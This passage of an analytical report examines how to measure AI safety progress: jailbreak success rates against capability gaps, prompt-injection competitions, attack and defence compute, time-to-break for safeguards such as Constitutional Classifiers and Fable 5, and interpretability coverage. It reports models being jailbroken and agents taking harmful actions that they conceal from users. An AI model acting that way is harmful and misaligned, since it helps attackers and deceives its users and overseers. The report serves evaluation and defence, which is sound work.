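The log-odds version has another advantage, because it connects the formula to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch's formula, the log-odds of a benchmark score are *α*(*C* − *D*). If MMLU-Pro scores follow that curve, subtracting the target's log-odds from the attacker's cancels the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

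gap = *α*(*C*_attacker − *C*_target)

The gap is then the difference between two index values, multiplied by a constant, so researchers could keep using the formula when models get too close to full marks on MMLU-Pro. Using a difference also avoids the problem with ratios of safety to capability.

The intercept *b* is the most useful number for measuring progress. If it falls from −0.79 for one frontier model to −2 for the next, the success rate of an equally capable attacker falls from 31% to 12%, which would be an improvement in robustness at a given level of capability. If the two models' slopes also differ, comparing the predicted success rates at a stated gap is safer. Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker needed a larger capability advantage over Llama 3 models than over Qwen2.5 models to reach the same success rate.

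The formula's curve for the Qwen2.5 family also closely matched the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were not used to fit it. But the closed models were all more capable than every attacker, so the comparison tested only one end of the curve.

Its absolute predictions are less reliable. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests, every attacker succeeded more often, although success still rose with the attacker's ability. With a sample of only 50 requests, an observed rate of 29% also has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

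### Does capability bring robustness?

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues also plotted the highest attack success rate against the target's own exam score. An S-shaped curve fitted to the points showed that capability accounted for 83% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.83). They left out four early Llama models that were much more robust than the curve predicted.

UK AISI found almost no link between models' capability and their robustness to attack. When it compared scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with the success of attacks that people had devised in the 2025 competition, the *R*² was only 0.097. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success in the later competition (*R*² = 0.096).

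With only 13 models, that correlation has a 95% interval from roughly −0.74 to 0.29, so the result is compatible with no link or a fairly strong one. But an *R*² of 0.83 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.91, well outside the interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The studies differ most obviously in the kind of attacker. The AI attackers started over on each request, whereas people can apply what they discover on one request to the next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that OpenAI's o3 may have done worse because it joined the competition late, presumably after participants had gained practice. If attackers improve as fast as targets do, the capability gap stays the same, and so does the predicted attack success rate.

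This could explain why robustness doesn't improve over the years, but it is less convincing for models in the same competition. Largely the same people attacked all of them, so according to the formula, the attackers should have had more trouble with the more capable models.

The tasks also differed. HarmBench tests whether a chatbot will give its user a harmful answer, while the competitions tested agents with tools. Many of the competition attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker's text reaches the agent through a web page, email or file. In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

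The correlation between capability and robustness was about the same in the later competition, which had only indirect attacks, as in the one that also included direct attacks. It should have been weaker in the later competition if greater capability helps models recognise dangerous questions but not ignore instructions hidden in documents. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that the tasks explain the disagreement, though the evidence is weak because there were so few models.

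The evidence better fits the explanation that companies put unequal effort and resources into defence. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much companies put into building and testing them. It adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its filter doesn't keep up with its capabilities.

The competition results support the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Robustness did rise with capability among Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, where the safety work is probably more alike. Attacks succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable.

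The four Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues left out support this explanation too. Three were Llama 2 models, whose safety training made them refuse even some harmless requests. The fourth, Llama 3 8B, appears to have had adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks. Leaving these models out removed some of the best evidence that a developer's choices can outweigh capability. The *R*² of 0.83 measures how closely capability and robustness are related among models with less unusual protection.

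The range of models tested also affects the correlation. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to o3, while the competitions concentrated on leading models of the time. By the earlier formula for narrower ranges, a correlation of 0.91 would fall to about 0.74 among models with half the spread in capability, and to 0.48 with a quarter of the spread. It would fall to 0.31 only with about a seventh of the spread. These figures are only a rough guide because the studies used different capability tests. The narrower range probably explains part, but not all, of the disagreement.

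It seems most likely that capability helps a developer build a robust model but doesn't make a model robust by itself. Outsiders can't test this properly, because developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety training.

### The cost of attack and defence

The same defensive effort may give a developer more or less protection as models grow. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the effort of attackers and defenders in compute, the amount of calculation used. Their models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, are now far behind the frontier, and most only sorted texts into two categories, such as spam and genuine email. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

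Model size alone did not reliably protect against attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model but under 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, the same attack worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of its size.

Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but used more compute in total because each round required more.

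Attackers also gained steadily from extra compute. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with another straight line in log-odds:

logit(attack success rate) = *a* × log(attack compute) + *c*

With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a hundred times as much compute would multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a success rate of 1% to about 9%. The capability-gap model also predicts log-odds, so a study could include both the gap and compute in one formula.

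Howe and colleagues found that attackers had the advantage over defenders at every model size they studied. On the spam task, they calculated how much compute an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender used more compute for adversarial training. When the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, but this is an extrapolation from small models.

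Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these data with a different question: how much must a defender spend to bring the success of a fixed attack down to 10%? In eight spam classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the cost grew as

defence compute ∝ *N*^0.60

where *N* is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for its defence. The compute for its original training grew tenfold, so defence took a falling share of the total, from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

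The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, but differences in training add further uncertainty. The smallest model had up to 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, which may have made large models look easier to defend than they are. For the four smallest models, which were all trained the same way, the interval is −0.37 to 0.87.

The result also depends on the training method. When the defender trained only on a weaker attack, the stronger attack's success rate stayed above 10% for models of every size. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

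This encouraging result is compatible with the attacker's advantage found in the earlier analysis, because Canale held the attack fixed. A real attacker can respond to a better defence by putting more resources into the attack.

Counting only the compute an attacker uses can also be misleading. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that larger models took more compute to attack but did not necessarily become more robust in proportion. Each query to a larger model uses more compute, so the total can rise even if the attacker needs just as many attempts.

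### Results on newer models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks and 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The two attack methods used against all three models succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 5.76% against the older Opus 4.8. Against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, they succeeded 8.19% of the time, three times the rate for Fable 5, which it replaced.

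Both methods were among the four that Panfilov and colleagues had used, so newer models aren't always more robust against AI attackers either. Three models from one company can't establish a general trend, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. But the result shows that a developer's new version can be less robust than the previous one.

An attack's success rate also doesn't measure how good the answers are. Attacks often make answers worse, which gives some protection even when the safeguards fail, but this protection is weaker for more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 attacks on Claude models and measured the models' remaining ability on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest effort setting, lost 7.7%.

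If attackers succeeded equally often against both models, the two would score the same on robustness, although attackers would get more capable help from Opus. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to assume that attacks will make frontier models much less capable. Their results come from one company's models, so the size of the effect may differ for other companies' models.

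### What a robustness score must specify

Evaluators who report a robustness score for a frontier model have to state how capable the attacker was. Under the capability-gap formula, a fixed attacker succeeds less often as targets become more capable, even if nobody improves the safeguards. Canale therefore recommends testing with both a fixed attacker and one whose capability increases with the target's. If only the fixed attacker's success rate falls, the likely cause is the widening gap in capability.

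Real attackers may be less capable than the newest model, since closed models usually refuse to help with attacks. Attackers can cheaply remove this refusal from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to UK AISI's trends report, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that lag holds steady, the capability gap between the best closed model and an attacker who switches to each new open model will stay roughly the same from year to year.

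Replaying old attacks takes less work than developing new ones, but it makes the score depend on which models the attacks were collected against. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A test built mainly from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model appear safer than it is.

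The score should also be reported with the number of attempts per request and a clear standard of success. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice the official attack success rate of 8.5%. Results also depend on the judge. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models with indirect prompt injections, a language model counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful, and a simpler automatic check counted 15.4%.

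The target model's settings can also distort the result. In *INFUSE*, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded only 3.2% of the time because a spending limit cut its runs short, so the low rate is not evidence of robustness. Dziemian and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models they tested to make the comparison fair. When they replayed attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was 30% with reasoning and 35% without it, so researchers should report the setting with each score.

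Evaluators should report results separately for each category of request. UK AISI found that models were much easier to attack on other subjects than on biological weapons, where some companies have concentrated their defences. An average across categories could improve because protection against fraud got better, even if protection against biological misuse got worse.

Finally, a score has to account for wrongly refused requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Canale's proposed standard therefore combines upper limits on the rate of harmful answers, the rate of refusals on harmless requests and the loss of capability. The harmless requests should include some close to the dangerous subject, such as ordinary biology questions, because a crude filter is most likely to block those.

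A complete result might read as follows, with invented numbers. Against the best model publicly available on 1 December, an equally capable AI attacker with 25 attempts per request succeeded on 8% of 500 biological requests. The model refused 3% of ordinary biology questions and lost no measurable capability. The margin of error on the 8% would be about 2.4 percentage points. With 50 requests it would be 7.5 points, too wide to tell whether the next model, with a 4% attack success rate, was more robust.

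## How long new safeguards last before they are broken

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works for a fixed amount of effort, while time-to-break measures how many working hours an attacker needs to achieve a defined success. The two are related, because an attacker with a larger capability advantage succeeds more often per attempt and so needs fewer hours. Time-to-break is easier to plan with, because a company that expects a specialist to need 40 hours to break its filter can consider which attackers have that expertise and time.

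### Whose hours, and what they must achieve

A time of seven hours is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's safeguard testers are specialists, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

How long a safeguard lasts in testing also depends on the testers' access. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026, its team could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the AI model that monitored the conversations. The team also saw immediately how the filters had classified each message. Real attackers get no such feedback, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. This "grey-box" access speeds up the search for a way past the safeguards, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer.

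Most published tests measure the time until someone finds a universal jailbreak, a single attack that defeats the safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies, whose team at UK AISI looks for such attacks, compares one to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. Davies is concerned with harmful projects that take many exchanges with a model, for which one lucky answer is not enough. The blogger Simon Willison objected to this standard when Anthropic offered a reward for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. He thought an attack that worked on only some of them would also have revealed a worrying gap, and he is right about attackers who need just one answer.

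Working hours measure a safeguard's strength better than calendar days, which also depend on how many people attack it. In one public trial, 339 people put in about 3,700 hours within a week. One person working 40 hours a week would need almost two years to do the same.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known figures come from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. For one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public weakness. For another, released six months later, an expert needed over 7 hours and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the main difference was the effort required, which rose about 40-fold.

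The later model was probably harder to break, but nobody can say by how much, because each figure comes from one search, and a search can end early or late by luck. If each model had a constant chance of breaking in any given hour, the 95% interval for the ratio between their average times to break would run from just above 1 to about 1,600. The figures therefore don't show that safeguards become 40 times stronger every six months.

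The choice of models is also a problem. UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems and presented this pair as an example of significant progress in one of the best-defended areas. It did not name the developers. If the two models came from different companies, the gap may reflect how much each company spent on defence rather than what changed in six months. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the suitably narrow claim that the expert time needed is increasing for certain models and certain categories of request.

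UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But the time needed to break the safeguards varied widely. Some very recent models could be broken with basic attacks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours.

The time needed to break safeguards also varied within a single model. Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference nearly as large as the one between the two models released six months apart. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers of open-weight models cannot stop users from switching off the filters, and cannot repair copies already downloaded.

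Even a complete break of a model's safeguards does not establish how much harm would follow. UK AISI measured whether a model complied with requests it should have refused, and cautions that this does not show whether a novice could use the answers.

### Tests of models released in 2026

Newer results mostly concern cyberattacks, and they don't continue the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

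In July, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI had called GPT-5.6's safeguards its most robust yet. The results don't disprove this, because UK AISI's extensive grey-box access may have made its task easier than in April.

OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The best attack it found let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI improved them. Human experts still kept finding other attacks within hours. A large number of GPU-hours spent on automated search is therefore weak evidence that a skilled person would need a long time to break the safeguards.

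Results for the next model were better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that produced forbidden help and left the model capable enough for the jailbreak to count as serious. However, OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added defences against them. The system card gives no hours for the four organisations, so their result can't be compared with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

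Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, shows that how long safeguards last depends heavily on what counts as a break. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). XOOMAR reports in a post on a site for software developers that an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours also found none.

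Anthropic withdrew Fable three days after its launch to comply with a US government order. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* traces the order to reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, their technique got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply code for exploiting one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities it had been shown were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

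A hacker's claim to have broken Fable shortly after its release led to a similar dispute. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. Fable's safeguards had survived thousands of hours of expert work without a universal jailbreak, but they lasted three days at most if any bypass counts.

In July, Anthropic proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks to replace the yes-or-no question. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The draft applies the scale to an invented jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a real software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then but would get the lowest level today, because every security scanner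 now detects the flaw.

Counting a bypass as a break only if it gives an attacker more than ordinary tools do is a sensible way to assess risk, but it makes progress harder to measure. As ordinary tools improve, fewer bypasses will count as breaks, and time-to-break will increase even if the safeguard stays the same. To tell whether safeguards are improving, evaluators have to keep the standard fixed or report results under both the old standard and the current one.

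### The Constitutional Classifiers trials

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) contains the fullest public data on how many hours attackers spend trying to break a safeguard. The classifiers are filters that check users' messages and the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

In the first trial, a bounty programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype safeguard. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

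Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

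Two features made the public trial easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally respond to suspicious users.

Red-teamers have since spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break a second generation of the filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak at the time of writing.

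### Attempts that end without a break

Leaving out failed attacks makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Suppose five equally skilled teams attack the same safeguard. Three succeed, after 4, 10 and 16 hours. The other two stop after 40 hours without breaking it. The average time for the three successes is 10 hours, but this ignores the 80 hours the other two teams spent without succeeding.

If the chance of a break is the same in every hour, a better estimate is

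average time-to-break = total hours worked / number of breaks

The five teams worked 4 + 10 + 16 + 40 + 40 = 110 hours and achieved three breaks, or about 37 hours per break. This formula works because, with a constant chance of a break per hour, every hour is equally informative, whichever team worked it. With only three breaks, the 95% interval is wide, from about 12 to 180 hours.

It is often doubtful that the chance is constant. Teams usually try known attacks early, so the chance may be high in the first hours and then fall. It may also rise as a team gets to know the system. In this example, if the chance were constant, an average of 37 hours would mean 35% of teams succeed within 16 hours, but three of the five did. With so few teams, the difference could easily be luck.

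Evaluators can avoid the assumption by reporting the share of teams that had succeeded at each point: 20% by 4 hours, 40% by 10 hours, 60% by 16 hours and still 60% at 40 hours. The median is then 16 hours, but evaluators can't calculate an average because nobody knows when the last two teams would have succeeded.

Both methods also require that teams stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success, such as the end of a contract. If the two teams gave up because they had run out of ideas, their next 40 hours would have been less productive than average, and the estimate of 37 hours would be too low.

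The table applies the formula to Anthropic's trials. The last column gives the lowest average time compatible with the result at 95% confidence. If no one broke the safeguard, that is about a third of the hours worked.

| Trial and standard | Hours | Breaks | Hours per break | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bounty, universal jailbreak | 3,000 | 0 | No estimate | 1,000 |
| 2025 public trial, universal jailbreak | 3,700 | 1 | 3,700 | 780 |
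| 2025 public trial, borderline case included | 3,700 | 2 | 1,850 | 590 |
| 2025 public trial, any participant who got all eight answers | 3,700 | 4 | 925 | 400 |
| Second generation, universal jailbreak | 1,700 | 0 | No estimate | 570 |

In the public trial, the estimate varies fourfold depending on what counts as a break. The second generation's limit is lower than the original bounty trial's only because its testers worked fewer hours. To show with 95% confidence that the second generation lasts more than 3,700 hours on average, they would have had to work about 11,000 hours without breaking the safeguards.

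The formula counts every hour equally, but many people in a public contest are beginners, whose hours may contribute almost nothing. A few experts might have broken the same filters in far fewer hours, so these figures don't show that the filters were hundreds of times stronger than the model UK AISI broke in seven hours. Trials would be easier to compare if organisers reported hours separately by level of experience.

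### Better attackers and repaired safeguards

An unchanged safeguard can become quicker to break because attackers get better AI. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI also says its newer AI attackers are more efficient, so the same amount of computing now produces a more effective test.

OpenAI's tests of older models suggest how large the effect can be. OpenAI had AI attackers write prompts seeking dangerous biological help, then gave the prompts to several models. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, refused only 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk category, while GPT-6 Astra, from September, refused 97.3%. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the attackers' task was to write prompts that would defeat earlier models. OpenAI also tested the models without their usual filters. The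 5.8% figure therefore shows how poorly a recent model's refusal training can hold up against attacks designed for it, not how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in ordinary use.

Human testers also improve. The private organisations that test OpenAI's models have worked on several launches and refine their methods each time. If they take six hours to break one model's safeguards and just as long to break its successor's, the newer safeguards may well be stronger.

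Testing last year's safeguard again with this year's attackers separates the two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old safeguard took 10 hours to break last year. This year's attackers break it in 4 hours and need 20 hours for the new one. Then

20 / 10 = (20 / 4) × (4 / 10)

The new safeguard is five times as strong as the old one against the same attackers, which is absolute progress. But attackers now need only 0.4 times as long as before to break the same safeguard, so protection at the frontier has only doubled. The 4-hour result is needed to separate these two changes.

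By the time a test result is published, the developer may have changed the safeguards that testers broke. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and OpenAI then updated them. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and no one has published a time for the version that went on sale.

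Developers now repair safeguards continuously. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock, as well as tests to ensure that old ones stay blocked. But blocking one jailbreak doesn't necessarily make the next much harder to find. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

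For a safeguard under constant repair, the time to the first break matters less than the share of time during which a working attack exists. If each repair holds for an average time *T* before the next break, and the developer then takes an average time *R* to fix it, that share is

*R* / (*T* + *R*)

If a new break appears 30 days after each repair and takes 2 days to fix, users can exploit the model about 6% of the time. Halving the repair time would reduce this to about 3%, as would doubling the time to break. But the developer can't start a repair until it learns of the break, and criminals have a strong incentive to keep a good jailbreak secret. For an open-weight model, the repair time is effectively infinite, because downloaded copies can always be broken.

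### The adaptation buffer

If experts can break every system, a safeguard's main value may be delay. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a dangerous capability and when malicious actors can make practical use of it. In that time, defenders can fix vulnerable software, for example, or governments can pass new rules.

Safeguards on the best models cannot extend the buffer indefinitely. The cost of developing a model with any given level of ability has historically fallen fast, so the same capability eventually appears in models without good protection. A simple way to write the length of the buffer is

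buffer = *W* + min(*B*, *L*)

where *W* is the warning time before the model's release, *B* is the time from release until malicious actors break its safeguards in practice, and *L* is the time from release until they can get the same capability from an unprotected model. All three are in calendar time, so *B* depends on the number and skill of the attackers as well as on the hours of work required.

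In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The company released Claude Fable 5, which has similar capabilities, in June, so defenders had about two months' warning. If Fable's safeguards held until an open-weight equivalent arrived six months later, in line with the lag that UK AISI reported, defenders would have roughly eight months to prepare before malicious actors could use these capabilities. If malicious actors broke the safeguards within a week, defenders would have little more than two months.

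Once *B* exceeds *L*, stronger safeguards on the original model no longer lengthen the buffer. In this example, safeguards that could hold for five years would provide the same eight-month buffer as safeguards that held for six months.

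## How much of the newest models can be interpreted

Interpretability coverage measures how much of a model's internal workings researchers can explain, unlike attack success rates and time-to-break, which measure its behavior. Coverage estimates depend heavily on the test used; for example, one study of OpenAI's GPT-4 supports a figure of 98% by one test and 10% by another.

### Activations, neurons and features

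A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. These numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations depend on the text. They hold what the model has computed so far, such as the language of a passage or the likely end of a sentence.

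A neuron is a small unit within a layer. It computes one number from the list, then adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number. Researchers can interpret a neuron by looking at which texts activate it or which words its pattern makes the model more likely to write.

Early results were discouraging because many individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition model, for example, reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. If that is right, the natural unit to study is the feature, a pattern of activations that corresponds to one concept.

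A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for features. It has a dictionary of patterns *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ, often millions of them, and rebuilds each activation *h* from just a few:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ, with almost every *z* equal to zero

Here *b* is a constant and each *z* is the strength of one pattern. Training adjusts the dictionary to bring the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. After training, they or another language model label the patterns by reading the texts that activate them.

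The number of patterns in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a poor guide to how much it explains. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an earlier autoencoder had 34 million patterns, but only 12 million ever activated in a long test. The paper's own autoencoder, trained on GPT-4, had 16 million patterns, and all but 7% were in use.

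### Variance explained and lost predictions

The simplest measure of coverage compares the rebuilt activations with the originals:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the method does no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means it reproduces the activations perfectly. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the method's error is 0.15, the method scores 0.7, which means it explains 70% of the variance.

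A high score for explained variance does not guarantee that researchers understand a model's activations. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could explain all the variance by giving every activation its own pattern, but the dictionary would then be as unreadable as the activations. The unexplained variance may also be small but important to what the model does.

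A second measure therefore tests whether the model still works with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals. Researchers look at the loss, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. One common formula compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero:

share of loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activations) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

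As an invented example, suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and rises to 13.0 when its activations are replaced with zeros, but only to 2.2 when they are replaced with the rebuilt activations. The share recovered is 10.8/11, or 98.2%. The GPT-4 autoencoder also scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues consider this figure misleading, because zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

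The researchers prefer to measure how much training compute a model would need to predict as well as GPT-4 does with the rebuilt activations. They found it was 10% of what OpenAI used for GPT-4's pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The 98.2% and the 10% describe the same autoencoder, and they differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the last small improvements take most of the compute. In the invented example, the loss rose by only 10%, but a developer might have to train with ten times the compute to reverse that.

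This autoencoder covered one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and that enlarging the autoencoder reduced the error less in larger models. A laboratory that used an autoencoder of the same size for each new, larger model would therefore expect coverage to fall, even if its method were just as good.

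### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

Circuit tracing explains single answers instead of whole layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues build a replacement model in which easier-to-read features replace neurons. For a given prompt, they then graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. The replacement is imperfect, so the graph also contains "error nodes" for the activity that the features fail to reproduce. Researchers can't interpret these nodes, but their size roughly indicates how much the explanation leaves out.

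Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step and hadn't just memorised the answer.

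The researchers report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is less exact than the ones above, since they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight. They say that even in the successful cases they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. Anthropic said the work takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

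### The return to neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computations took about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior on one grammar task.

The boldest claim came in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a "pole". Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure.

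The 1.7% and 90% figures, reported three years apart, are not directly comparable because they come from different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata says the newer figure depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is a matter of judgement whether it responds to one thing or three. Some of the increase may also be due to changes in the models. When Cammarata retrained an old image model with a more modern design, the share of interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

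Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in Goodfire's technical study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Finally, they switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could have repaired.

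Each of these results is weaker than it first appears. The 95% comes from comparing passages that activate a neuron with random text, so few of the comparisons are difficult. In the invented example above, where a 10% rise in loss was equivalent to a 90% cut in compute, a 2.9% rise would be equivalent to a cut of about half.

The test also covered only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study, repeated it on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. Bigger models are therefore much harder to interpret when measured by how much a researcher would have to explain, although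 they are easier when measured by share. The amount to explain is the better guide to the work ahead at the frontier.

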